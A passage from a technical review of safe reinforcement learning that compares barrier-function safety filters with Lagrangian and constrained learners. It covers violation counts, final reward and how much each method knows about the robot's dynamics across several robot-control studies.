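The most direct test is of the implicit safe set algorithm (ISSA), which finds a safe action by querying a simulator one step ahead. Zhao and colleagues ran it in eight settings built on Safety Gym. In six of them a point-shaped robot drives to a series of goals, and in the other two it pushes a box to them. Each setting has one or four obstacles of size 0.05 or 0.15, which are either hazards (circles on the floor that the robot can enter at a cost) or pillars (solid objects it can hit). PPO proposes the actions and ISSA corrects them. Zhao and colleagues compared this combination with plain PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, and PPO with Safety Layer, setting the cost limit to 0 for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. They averaged the results over five seeds.

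The table gives each learner's average cost over all of training as a percentage of plain PPO's. The last column gives the final reward with ISSA, also relative to plain PPO's.

| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Safety Layer | ISSA | Reward with ISSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 1 hazard, size 0.05 | 86% | 94% | 111% | 0% | 108% |
| Goal, 4 hazards, size 0.05 | 80% | 68% | 96% | 0% | 96% |
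| Goal, 1 hazard, size 0.15 | 76% | 40% | 105% | 0% | 101% |
| Goal, 4 hazards, size 0.15 | 65% | 30% | 106% | 0% | 90% |
| Goal, 1 pillar, size 0.15 | 24% | 49% | 106% | 0% | 106% |
| Goal, 4 pillars, size 0.15 | 16% | 22% | 78% | 0% | 97% |
| Push, 1 hazard, size 0.15 | 38% | 23% | 61% | 0% | 84% |
| Push, 4 hazards, size 0.15 | 75% | 39% | 121% | 0% | 73% |

With ISSA, the cost stays at zero throughout training in all eight settings. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO reduce cost in every setting but never eliminate it. They do worst with a single small hazard, probably because the robot enters it so rarely that there is little cost to learn from. Safety Layer has a higher training cost than plain PPO in five settings, which is consistent with its poor results in GUARD.

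These percentages don't translate directly into numbers of unsafe steps, because a hazard's cost is the depth of the intrusion. Clipping the edge of a circle for ten steps can add less cost than crossing the middle in three. Each step of contact adds a cost of 1 only in the pillar settings. Every figure is also relative to PPO's, so 16% could mean a dozen contacts or several thousand. A few entries look like copying errors. Safety Layer has identical training and final costs in two different settings, and CPO has the same final cost, 32.8% of PPO's, in three. These problems don't affect the entries where ISSA's cost is zero.

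The filter doesn't reduce reward much here. Zhao and colleagues calculate that ISSA earns 95% ± 9% of what the three constrained baselines earn. Compared with plain PPO, ISSA does worst in the harder pushing task, where it earns 73% of PPO's reward and PPO-Lagrangian earns 72%.

However, PPO-Lagrangian starts with much less. It has the robot's sensor readings and the cost signal. ISSA can also step the physics engine forward with a trial action, look at the outcome, and restore the earlier state. Its model is therefore the environment itself, with no error at all. It also relies on a safety index that Zhao and colleagues designed by hand:

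φ = σ + d_min − d − k · (rate of change of d)

Here d is the distance to the centre of the nearest obstacle, d_min is the obstacle's size, and σ is a safety margin. The rate of change of d is negative when the robot approaches the obstacle, so φ rises with the robot's speed. The experiments use k = 0.5 for obstacles of size 0.15. Without the margin σ, a robot heading straight for such an obstacle at a speed of 1 must stay at least 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65 from its centre.

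The safety index needs the speed term. In an unsafe state that Zhao and colleagues picked at random, no available action could lower an index based on distance alone. They attribute Safety Layer's failure partly to this problem, because that method uses the benchmark's raw cost. Increasing k makes safe actions easier to find but makes the robot more cautious and lowers its reward, so the best k is the smallest one that always leaves a safe action. Their rule for choosing k uses the robot's maximum speed and acceleration limits, information that the Lagrangian learner doesn't have.

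The length of a time step matters too. An earlier conference version of ISSA (2021) assumed almost infinitely short steps. In a toy simulation with steps of 0.01 s, a filter that relied on this assumption let the index jump to a large positive value between steps 50 and 60. The newer version accounts for the actual step length and brought the index steadily down below zero. Its proof covers robots that move on a plane with deterministic dynamics, among obstacles so sparse that at most one is critical at any time.

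Zhao and colleagues also tried ISSA on a four-legged robot with 12 control dimensions and one hazard. It again had no violations and earned the highest reward of the five learners. But without parallel computing, the search took 0.46 s per action, which is far too slow for a real walking robot. The same search took 0.08 s for the point robot.

### Why Lagrangian learners violate early

The ISSA experiments give indirect evidence that PPO-Lagrangian prevents a smaller share of violations early in training. In seven of the eight settings, its cost relative to PPO's is higher over the whole of training than at the end. With one hazard of size 0.15, for example, its cost is 76% of PPO's over the whole run but 34% over the last five epochs. This is expected if the multiplier has to rise before it changes the policy, as in the delivery robot example. But the violations continue even after the multiplier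 has had time to rise. With a limit of 0, PPO-Lagrangian's lowest final cost in any setting is still 10.5% of PPO's.

Luo and Ma (2021) argue in *Learning Barrier Certificates* that constrained methods can't avoid violations during training, because a learner that knows the safe set only through observed costs needs some unsafe trajectories. They report that these methods had at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on a simple inverted pendulum, and that across their tasks the methods needed hundreds of violations to reach a decent reward.

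This argument assumes that the cost is zero until a violation occurs. If the cost rose as the robot approached the boundary, a learner that started from a safe policy and changed it slowly might correct the policy before a violation. In most of these experiments, the cost gives no such warning. Even the depth-based hazard cost in Safety Gym is zero until the robot reaches the edge of the circle.

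*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) proves a related limit that also applies to filters. It considers systems whose motion is the sum of a drift, which is how the system moves without control, and the effect of the control. If the drift is unknown, no controller that knows only the current state can guarantee zero violations, because at the edge of the safe set, for any action it takes, some possible drift would carry the system out.

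An arbitrarily short history of recent motion is enough to restore the guarantee of zero violations if the designer knows roughly how the controls act. For a vehicle, this means knowing that steering left turns it left, with bounds on how strongly. The last observed velocity already includes the drift, which is the motion the controls don't cause, so the controller only needs to correct its previous action by enough to push the system back inside the safe region. The guarantee therefore requires some prior knowledge, but possibly much less than an exact simulator.

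### Zero violations with a rough model or none

Cheng and colleagues start with a valid barrier function and a rough model, which a Gaussian process corrects as data come in. In their pendulum task, the safe set is everything within 1 radian of upright. The pendulum never leaves this set when the barrier filter corrects the actions of TRPO or DDPG, another standard learner, despite the 40% error in the initial model. The first policy is so poor that the filter holds the pendulum near the edge of the safe set, but the filter no longer intervenes by the last policy.

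Their other task is harder to model. The learner controls the fourth of five cars in a line. The model of its own car is crude, the model of the neighbouring drivers is inaccurate, and every car's acceleration includes random noise. The filter enforces a gap of 2 m. In the simulations, the filtered learners had no violations, while almost all trials without the filter had collisions, even late in training. DDPG never found a good policy for this task, with or without the filter, but the filtered version still kept the gap, which is strong evidence that a filter can keep the system safe even when learning fails.

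The experiment's only baselines are TRPO and DDPG without the filter. It includes no Lagrangian learner and no CPO. In the car task, however, the reward partly constrains both baselines. It includes a penalty of 500 divided by the gap (in metres) whenever a gap is 3 m or less, so a gap of 2 m incurs a penalty of 250. This makes them close to penalty baselines, though the penalty evidently did not prevent the collisions.

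Luo and Ma do without both the initial model and the ready-made barrier function. Their method, CRABS, starts from a policy that is safe but earns very little reward. It then alternates between collecting data, learning a dynamics model, learning a barrier certificate and improving the policy. A barrier certificate is like a barrier function for one particular policy: if h is non-negative now, it will also be non-negative after the policy's next action. Theirs has the form

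h(s) = 1 − log( 1 + exp( f(s) − f(s₀) ) ) − B(s)

where f is a neural network, s₀ is the starting state, and B is a hand-written function that is close to 0 on typical safe states and above 1 on unsafe ones. At the starting state the logarithm is log 2, so h is about 0.31. At any unsafe state h is negative, whatever the network's output. The network therefore only has to learn the remaining property, that the policy never leaves the region where h ≥ 0. To train it, CRABS searches that region for the states from which the policy would do worst, and adjusts f to fix them.

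During exploration, CRABS samples several actions from a noisy version of the policy and looks for one that keeps h non-negative even in the worst case within the model's error range. If it finds none, it uses the certified policy's own action.

CRABS had no violations on tasks where earlier methods had hundreds. In one task, the robot must swing a rod as far as possible without reaching 90°, so a good policy has to operate close to the limit. The tasks are small, though, with two to four state dimensions. Luo and Ma don't claim a formal guarantee, because the method depends on a neural network's estimate of its own error and on a search that may miss the worst state.

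### A barrier filter with thousands of violations

The studies above each introduce a filter and report that it works. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, include a barrier filter and a Lagrangian learner only as baselines for a third method, so they have no stake in which of the two does better. Their own method, AutoSafe, blends the policy's action with that of a backup controller:

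a = (1 − λ) · a_policy + λ · a_backup

The weight λ rises from 0 deep inside the safe region to 1 at its edge, and the learner adjusts how sharply it rises. Halfway to the edge, λ is 0.38 at the gentlest setting and practically zero at the sharpest.

All the methods build on SAC, another standard learner. They have to balance a cart-pole, control blood glucose with insulin, fly a quadrotor to a target inside a box, and steer a four-legged robot over uneven ground. Two of the other baselines are also relevant here. One adds a penalty to the reward, based on a Lyapunov function (a measure of how far the system is from a stable state). The other, SimplexRL, is a filter of the kind that hands over to a backup controller only at the edge of a safe region. These are the violations over training, with means and standard deviations over five seeds:

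| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 74 ± 4 | 24 ± 17 | 2,437 ± 625 | 1,896 ± 257 |
| Lagrangian | 99 ± 27 | 24 ± 16 | 262,756 ± 62,636 | 17,825 ± 3,829 |
| Lyapunov penalty | 19 ± 10 | 20 ± 15 | 8,391 ± 14,100 | 2,082 ± 989 |
| Barrier filter | 44 ± 10 | 13 ± 14 | 877 ± 162 | 17,502 ± 2,604 |
| SimplexRL | 0 | 0 | 50 ± 54 | 0.2 ± 0.4 |
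| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The barrier filter has fewer violations than the Lagrangian learner on all four tasks, but the difference is clear only on the cart-pole and the quadrotor. If each violation is one unsafe step, the quadrotor was outside its box for 26% of the Lagrangian learner's million training steps, compared with 0.09% for the filter. On the glucose task, the two methods' ranges overlap. On the four-legged robot, both methods have about nine times as many violations as SAC without any safety mechanism, and the Lyapunov penalty has far fewer than either.

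The Lagrangian learner also has more violations than plain SAC on the cart-pole and the quadrotor, even though it penalizes them. Its final return on the quadrotor is 0.0, so it apparently never learned the task, and a policy that can't fly will leave the box however high the multiplier is. Its very high violation count there is therefore weak evidence about Lagrangian methods in general. On the glucose task, the reward falls to −1,000 outside the permitted range, which effectively makes SAC a penalty baseline. That may be why SAC has about as many violations as the Lagrangian learner there.

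The barrier filter did not prevent every violation. Cao and colleagues report that its quadratic programme was sensitive to its parameters and often had no solution, especially near the boundary. They used one setting for all four tasks and say that further tuning might help. But the problem may be more basic, because their h is just the distance to each state limit. On the cart-pole, where the cart must stay within 0.5 m of the centre, this gives h = 0.5 − x on one side. The motor's force changes the cart's position only by first changing its speed, so at any moment h is falling at the same rate whatever force the filter applies.

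Suppose the cart is 0.10 m from the limit and moving towards it at 1 m/s. With the coefficient of 0.5 used in the experiments, the filter's condition allows h to fall at no more than 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 m/s. But h is falling at 1 m/s, and no force can change that instantly, so the programme, which has no slack variable in its published form, has no solution. The implementation may differ from this formula, since the filter did reduce violations from 74 to 44. Still, an h that ignores speed is not a valid barrier function for a cart with inertia, so the experiment tests a badly designed barrier more than the barrier method.

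SimplexRL's results support this reading. It checks whether

1 − sᵀPs > Δ

where s is the full state, including speeds, and Δ is a safety margin. The matrix P comes from the same calculation as the backup controller, so the safe region contains only states from which that controller can recover, at least according to a linear model. The expression on the left does the job of a barrier function, and SimplexRL has almost no violations on three tasks. Its 50 violations on the quadrotor disappear when Δ rises to 0.75.

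AutoSafe's zero violations also depend on the margin. With Δ = 0, it averages one violation on each of the two harder tasks. Its results in the main comparison match those for Δ = 0 on the two easier tasks and Δ = 0.5 on the two harder ones. AutoSafe and SimplexRL therefore used a margin that varied with the task, while the barrier filter used the same coefficient throughout.

A flawed filter also has more chances to fail when the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions, because it can fail each time it intervenes. In Cheng and colleagues' pendulum task, the filter's corrections died out. In a cart-pole test, Cao and colleagues placed the target 0.1 or 0.2 m from the point the backup controller steers toward, and the hard-switching filter's intervention rate stopped falling after about 20,000 steps.

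Cao and colleagues also trained AutoSafe on a physical cart-pole, where it learned safely in three runs at 50 actions per second. They don't describe physical tests of the barrier filter or the Lagrangian learner, so the comparison between the two families is based only on simulation.

### What happens before the count starts

How much a count of zero violations shows depends on what the safe learner already had when counting began. The experiments differ in this and in how much unsafe experience could have gone uncounted.

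| Study | Available at the start | Possible violations outside the count |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Exact simulator, hand-designed safety index | Trial actions in the simulator; data for Safety Layer's cost model |
| Cheng and colleagues | Valid barrier function, rough model | None needed |
| Luo and Ma | Safe initial policy, definition of the unsafe states | Any training of the initial policy |
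| Cao and colleagues | Linear model; backup controller for SimplexRL and AutoSafe | None needed |

Cheng and colleagues train their Gaussian process on data that the learner collects while the filter is on, so their results would include any violations. Cao and colleagues calculate the backup controller from equations, without running the system. Luo and Ma assume that a safe policy is available. An engineer could write one by hand for a pendulum, but a more complicated machine might need a trained policy, and the count would not include violations from that training.

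ISSA finds the nearest safe action by locating the boundary between safe and unsafe actions, which requires trying some unsafe ones in the simulator. The simulator then restores the earlier state, so these trials don't count as violations. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to protect a real robot, because a simulated crash damages nothing. But PPO-Lagrangian could also have trained in the simulator before its first counted step, and its violations there would have been equally harmless. The experiment therefore shows the value of using a simulator to check each action, but doesn't compare it with using the same simulator to train the policy in advance.

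Counting the cost of warm-up data can even reverse a ranking. Zhao and colleagues say that Safety Layer's cost model was learned from an offline dataset, so their training cost presumably excludes any cost incurred while collecting it. GUARD, by contrast, counts the unconstrained first third of Safety Layer's run, which probably explains why Safety Layer had twice TRPO-Lagrangian's training cost on Arm3. By the same rough estimate as before, the remaining two-thirds of that run averaged a cost of only about 0.0026 per step. If GUARD had started counting when the layer was switched on, Safety Layer's training cost would have been less than half of TRPO-Lagrangian's.

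## Final reward when actions are filtered

ISSA reduced reward only slightly in its own tests, but Safety Layer reduced it by almost half with GUARD's Drone. It is therefore unclear whether correcting actions lowers the final reward in general or only when the filter is bad. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner whose actions pass through an ideal filter can reach the same reward as the best policy that never breaks the constraint.

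### The cost of an ideal filter

The proof starts with the largest set of states from which some policy can keep the system safe forever. An action counts as safe if it is certain to keep the system in this set. The ideal filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged.

Oh and colleagues treat this filter as part of the environment. The learner proposes an action, the environment executes the filtered version, and the reward and next state depend on the executed action. Because the environment executes only safe actions, no filtered policy can earn more than the best safe policy. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, so the filter never changes them and the policy earns its full reward. The highest reachable reward with the filter is therefore the same as the highest reward a safe policy can earn without it. An algorithm that converges to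 the best policy in ordinary environments will also do so here, because the filtered environment also has fixed rules.

The theorem assumes that every episode starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the dynamics nor the filter changes over time. The last assumption excludes filters whose model improves during training, like that of Cheng and colleagues. The theorem guarantees only the reward of the best safe policy, which can be lower than that of the best policy overall. For the delivery robot, this is the detour's reward of 8 rather than the 10 for driving through the zone.

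Most barrier filters don't meet the second requirement, that safe actions stay unchanged. In the delivery robot example, the filter halves the proposed speed of 1 m/s, although a robot without inertia could have driven to the edge of the zone at that speed and stopped there safely. This restriction can permanently lower the reward if the best route runs along the edge, but it doesn't reduce the long-run reward if that route stays well clear of the zone.

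### A test in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a two-wheeled robot on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In Goal, the robot drives to a fixed target inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall. The ideal filter is impractical to compute exactly for a system of this size, so they trained two approximations in the simulator. Both rely on a fallback policy that tries to keep the robot safe.

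The value-based filter switches to the fallback policy when a neural network rates the situation as unsafe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the robot comes to a stop without a violation, since a parked robot stays safe. This check depends only on the accuracy of the simulator, not on that of the neural network. Neither filter uses a barrier condition, but both replace unsafe actions before execution.

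SAC learned the task with each filter. The baselines were CPO and SAC without a filter, and each method had five seeds. The rollout-based filter had no violations during training on either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either baseline.

On Goal, the filtered policies ended with about the same return as plain SAC. CPO's return was far lower after the common budget of 100,000 steps, but reached a similar level when trained to convergence. On Circle, where the budget was 150,000 steps, the rollout-based filter gave a clearly higher return than plain SAC or the value-based filter. CPO needed more than 150,000 steps to match plain SAC and the value-based filter, and it never reached the rollout-based filter's return.

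The comparison with plain SAC is more informative than the one with CPO because only the filter changes. CPO needs fresh data for each policy update, while SAC reuses old data, so limited training data favours SAC with or without a filter. CPO is also not a Lagrangian method, and the experiment doesn't include one. Plain SAC's training also discourages violations to some extent, because a violation ends the episode and forfeits all later reward.

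The result on Circle probably arose because plain SAC had not yet found the best safe policy. Driving fast near the wall causes crashes early in training, and Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter keeps the learner's data focused on useful driving. The theorem can't explain the result, because it shows only that filtering does no harm in the long run.

### What the learner records after a correction

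Suppose the delivery robot proposes 1 m/s, the filter reduces this to 0.5 m/s, and the robot moves 0.05 m. The learner can record either the proposed speed or the reduced speed as the action that produced this movement. Both records are true, but they have different consequences.

Recording the proposed action fits the theorem, which treats the filter as part of the environment. It also suits PPO, which updates a policy by comparing how likely the old and new versions are to choose the sampled action. The policy sampled 1 m/s, so recording 0.5 m/s would corrupt that comparison.

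Recording the executed action gives the learner accurate information about the robot, but no data on driving at 1 m/s so close to the zone. The learner has to estimate the value of that action without data, and if the estimate is too high, it may keep proposing the action. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids this problem in its version of SAC. The learner records only executed actions, but it also passes each new proposal through the filter before estimating its value.

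With either record, training doesn't discourage the policy from proposing unsafe actions. At 0.10 m from the zone, every proposal above 0.5 m/s leads to the same executed speed and the same reward, so there is no gradient to lower a proposal from 1 m/s to 0.9 m/s. This does no harm while the filter stays on, but the policy may come to rely on the filter.

A penalty for corrections removes this indifference. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, add the following term to the reward, apart from a weight:

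min( shortfall term, 0 ) + exp( −‖a_proposed − a_safe‖² / σ² ) − 1

When the proposed action breaks the barrier condition, the shortfall term is minus the amount by which it does so. In the example, the highest permitted speed is 0.5 m/s, so a proposal of 1 m/s gives a shortfall term of −0.5. With σ = 0.5, the exponential part is e⁻¹ − 1 ≈ −0.63, and the total is about −1.13. A proposal of 0.5 m/s has no penalty, although the robot moves the same way in both cases.

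In principle, this penalty doesn't lower the best achievable task reward, because a policy can reproduce any filtered behaviour without penalty by proposing the corrected actions itself. In practice, a policy adds noise to its actions while learning, so some proposals near the boundary will always be unsafe. The penalty can then push the robot further from the boundary than necessary.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that penalizing corrections to the agent's actions improved training. Their benchmark covers an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor holding its position in two dimensions. They compare three ways of keeping actions safe. Masking lets the policy choose only from safe actions. Projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, as a typical barrier filter does. Replacement uses some other safe action, such as a random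 one or the output of a backup controller.

All three kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms. The theorem requires only that the substitute action be safe, so it gives no reason to prefer projection, even though projection makes the smallest correction. Replacement may do better because projection leaves the system close to the boundary, where the next action is likely to need correcting too, whereas a backup controller brings it back towards the middle. The benchmark compares only methods with hard guarantees, so it can't show whether any of them gets more reward than a Lagrangian learner.

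### Training through the filter or adding it afterwards

Yang and colleagues tested how much a policy comes to rely on its filter. A simulated robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. It controls its velocity directly, so a barrier function based on distance alone is valid, unlike in Cao and colleagues' cart-pole task. The table shows how often each PPO policy succeeded in 1,000 random test environments.

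| Used during training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty for corrections | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The penalty makes almost no difference while the filter is on. When the filter is removed, the policy trained with the filter but without the penalty drops to 38.7%, below the 51.4% for a policy that never had a filter. The filtered policy never had to learn to avoid obstacles, while the unfiltered one lost some reward for collisions during training.

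When the filter is turned off, the safe behaviour that remains comes more from training with the penalty than from training with the filter. The two policies trained with the penalty differ by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance in 1,000 tests. The filter's contribution is clearer when the robot's motion is noisy, with the policy that had both reaching 91.7% and the policy that had only the penalty reaching 87.6%. The filter also prevented violations during training. None of these baselines is a Lagrangian method.

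Engineers may have good reasons to remove a filter. Yang and colleagues wanted to run their policy on a real humanoid robot, where noisy position estimates make a filter less reliable. Their policy avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter.

The reverse procedure, adding a filter only after training, keeps the system safe but usually lowers the reward. Yun and colleagues tested both procedures on a simulated quadrotor that has to stay below a ceiling while tracking a loop that extends above it. Removing the filter after training left no safe episodes. Because the loop crosses the ceiling, a policy trained without a penalty has an incentive to keep choosing actions that the filter must correct. Adding the filter to a policy that had trained without it kept every episode safe, but the tracking errors were 41–45% larger than for a policy that had trained with the filter.

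A policy trained without the filter is optimised for routes that the robot executes in full. If the filter stops the robot halfway, the rest of the route may no longer make sense. Training with the filter can lead the policy to a different route from the start.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *FAITH*, using a filter learned without a model of the dynamics. One neural network estimates the worst future violation after an action, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. A second network corrects actions for which this estimate is too high, and PPO trains the task policy with the corrections in place. On a Safety-Gymnasium task where a car drives in circles, FAITH's return was 19.2, but it fell to 9.0 when PPO no longer trained through the filter.

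Their simplest test also compares learned and exact filters. A point on a line must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest 2 units away. The controller sets only the point's acceleration, so it has to brake early. The optimal controller is known, so the test shows exactly how much each filter reduces the reward.

| Controller | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal safe controller | −219.37 | 100% |
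| PPO trained through an exact barrier filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| PPO trained through FAITH's learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| FAITH without training through the filter | −230.45 | 97.5% |
| PPO trained through a simplified barrier filter, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| PPO trained through a simplified barrier filter, permissive setting | −187.46 | 0% |

The exact filter leaves the return almost unchanged, consistent with the theorem. The learned filter lowers it by about 0.6% of the optimal return, a small loss given that it doesn't need a model. These figures are averages over three seeds, using the safest of three late checkpoints from each run, so they may make the learned filter look somewhat better than it is.

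The simplified filter assumes the point can change its speed instantly. It loses 10% of the return at its cautious setting and still isn't perfectly safe. At its permissive setting, it earns a higher return than the optimal safe controller, but only because it violates the constraint in every episode.

### The price of an overly cautious safe set

A filter also lowers the final reward if it forbids safe states. Suppose the delivery robot is 0.5 m wide and its best route leads through a 0.8 m gap between two obstacles. A margin of 0.1 m on each side leaves the route open, but a margin of 0.2 m closes it, and more training cannot recover the lost reward.

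Yun and colleagues measure this effect most clearly. Their method, PS2-RL, builds its barrier function from a backup policy. A state counts as safe if the backup policy can bring the system from there to a small region known to be safe, within a fixed time and without a violation on the way. A better backup policy can do this from more states, so the filter forbids fewer of them. Yun and colleagues compare a simple hand-designed backup policy with one trained with reinforcement learning to reach the safe region quickly.

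The two tasks are steering a vehicle along a lane and flying the quadrotor's loop. In both, the reference path is designed to leave the safe set, so the controller has to follow it as closely as safety permits. The reward is the negative tracking cost, but Yun and colleagues report tracking errors instead. The seven baselines include PS2-RL with the hand-designed backup policy. Each method has ten seeds, with 1,000 test episodes per seed. The errors below are averages over the middle half of the seeds.

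| Method | Type | Lane: sideways error | Lane: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error | Quadrotor: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty of 1 | Penalty | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| SAC, penalty of 1,000 | Penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Lagrangian | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| CPO | Constrained, not Lagrangian | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |
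| CBF-RL | Barrier filter | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| MPS | Other safety filter | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | Barrier filter | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | Barrier filter | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

The two versions of PS2-RL show how much the safe set affects tracking error. On the lane task, the learned backup policy can recover the vehicle from 33% of the tested states, compared with 23% for the hand-designed one, and the sideways error falls from 0.97 m to 0.53 m. On the quadrotor, the share of relevant states that are recoverable rises from 60% to 84%, and the position error falls by more than half. Most of the added recoverable states are just below the ceiling, where the quadrotor needs to fly to follow the loop closely.

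Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. The reference path swings 2.5 m to either side, but the vehicle must stay within 1.8 m of the centre. A vehicle that followed the path perfectly within that limit, and stayed at the limit while the path was beyond it, would still have a root-mean-square error of about 0.36 m. The learned backup policy's 0.53 m is therefore closer to the best possible result than it appears.

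SAC-Lagrangian has almost the same sideways error as PS2-RL with the learned backup, but leaves the safe set in 70% of episodes. Being able to break the constraint evidently didn't help it track the path better. On the quadrotor, SAC-Lagrangian is less safe and less accurate than PS2-RL. The comparison favours PS2-RL in one respect, since its filter is given the equations of motion.

The other barrier method, CBF-RL, has a larger tracking error than SAC-Lagrangian on both tasks. That comparison is partly unfair because the Lagrangian policy breaks the constraint so often. Policies trained with a penalty of 1,000 are a better benchmark because they are safe in practically every episode. They also track much more accurately than CBF-RL, so the filter does reduce reward here. On the quadrotor, Yun and colleagues attribute the loss to a barrier condition that can correct only the thrust, not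 the rotation. The filter can make the quadrotor climb less steeply but can't tilt it away from the ceiling. Whether barrier methods earn more reward than penalties or Lagrange multipliers therefore depends heavily on the barrier method.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off within a single barrier method in tests on a simulated humanoid. The robot walks at a commanded speed and must stay out of protected areas. The barrier filter corrects the speed command of a fixed walking policy, and the filter's gain sets how quickly the robot may approach a protected area.

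| Method | Safe episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2428 |
| Barrier filter, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2094 |
| Barrier filter, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2182 |
| Barrier filter, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2362 |
| Barrier filter, gain 5 | 94.80% | 2373 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2365 |

At its most cautious setting, the barrier filter reduces return by 14% compared with no filter. At a gain of 1, it reduces return by less than 3%, about the same as FAITH, but has roughly 12 unsafe episodes out of 4,096, compared with 2 for FAITH. A badly chosen gain can therefore reduce return far more than the choice between these two methods.

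In a harder version of the task, the robot is pushed at the start of each episode and sometimes can't both keep its balance and stay clear of the protected area. FAITH lets the robot fall away from the area. FAITH has a return of 80.0 and is safe in 85.5% of episodes, compared with 115.5 and 84.5% for the most cautious barrier filter. Its reward is much lower, and the difference in safety could be due to chance, although FAITH also has the smallest average intrusion in the episodes where every method fails.

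The same paper includes RCRL, a Lagrangian method whose multiplier varies from state to state and whose constraint applies to the worst moment of an episode, so it suits a state-wise constraint better than an ordinary Lagrangian learner does. Its results on the point-on-a-line task varied widely between seeds, and it had violations on the car task, where FAITH had none. Zhang and colleagues left it out of the humanoid tests because they found that it performed poorly there.

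### Blocked exploration

Even a filter with a large enough safe set could keep the learner from finding a good policy, because it slows the delivery robot in front of the zone but never steers it around the zone. If the only reward is on the other side of the room, the robot earns nothing until it happens to find the detour. A Lagrangian learner could drive through the zone, collect the reward, and look for a safer route later. The optimality theorem doesn't rule out the filtered learner's failure, because it assumes an algorithm that explores enough to converge.

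The experiments show little sign of this problem. In the navigation task of Yang and colleagues, the filtered learners converged faster than the others. The rollout-based filter of Oh and colleagues sped up learning on Circle and made little difference on Goal. But these tasks reward the robot continuously, for getting closer to the goal or for driving well along the circle. The tracking tasks of Yun and colleagues also give feedback at every step. Such rewards indicate when a learner is stuck and which way it should go, so the tests provide little evidence about tasks where the only reward comes at the end.

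## How much the results depend on a model of the dynamics

A filter has to predict where an action leads if it is to reject an unsafe one in time. The studies differ greatly in where this prediction comes from, and the usual label, "model-free", can be misleading. In their review, Kushwaha and Biron define model-free methods as those that rely only on interaction data, and they find that the field has shifted decisively towards them since 2017. But Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that most barrier-based methods use information from a model. Both can be true, because a method may train its policy without a model and still use one to enforce safety. In ISSA, for example, PPO trains the policy without a model, but the filter queries a simulator.

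The table orders the earlier comparisons by what the barrier method or its closest substitute knows.

| Knowledge of the dynamics | Study | Result with corrected actions | Lagrangian or other constrained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equations | Yun and colleagues | No unsafe test episodes | SAC-Lagrangian unsafe in 41–70% of test episodes |
| Simulator it can query | Zhao and colleagues (ISSA) | No violations in training | PPO-Lagrangian at 16–86% of plain PPO's training cost |
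| Rough equations, corrected with data | Cheng and colleagues | No violations in training | None |
| Model fitted to data | Luo and Ma | No violations in training | At least 80 unsafe trajectories on the pendulum |
| Observed costs only | Zhao and colleagues (Safety Layer in GUARD) | Lower final cost than TRPO-Lagrangian in 8 of 45 suites | TRPO-Lagrangian lower in most of the rest |

The clear failures are all in the table's last row, but this doesn't prove that knowing the dynamics made the difference, because researchers have exact equations mainly for simple machines, where a valid barrier function is also easier to find. There are also exceptions. Cao and colleagues' barrier filter had a model but still did badly, probably because its barrier function ignored speed. FAITH learned its filter without a model and kept a simulated humanoid safe in 99.95% of episodes.

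### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A Lagrangian learner needs neither a dynamics model nor a barrier function. If a filter that uses both has fewer violations, the reason could be that it corrects actions before execution, but it could also be the knowledge contained in the model or the barrier function.

Researchers could give the Lagrangian learner the same information. The barrier function can supply its cost, so that the learner is penalized for approaching an obstacle too fast as well as for hitting it. The learner can also practise in the model first, as with ISSA's simulator. If the filter's designers collected data to fit the model, the Lagrangian learner should get the same number of extra steps. Both methods should also use the same constraint.

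Sensors can also give one side of a comparison an advantage. PECTS, the method of Kaypak and colleagues, is not given the dynamics, the reward or the safe set at the start, but a safety sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, including states that the robot has never entered. In the simulations, the sensor is a lidar with 36 beams and a range of 5 m. For a fair comparison, an ordinary Lagrangian learner would need the same labels.

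### A filter that uses a fitted linear model

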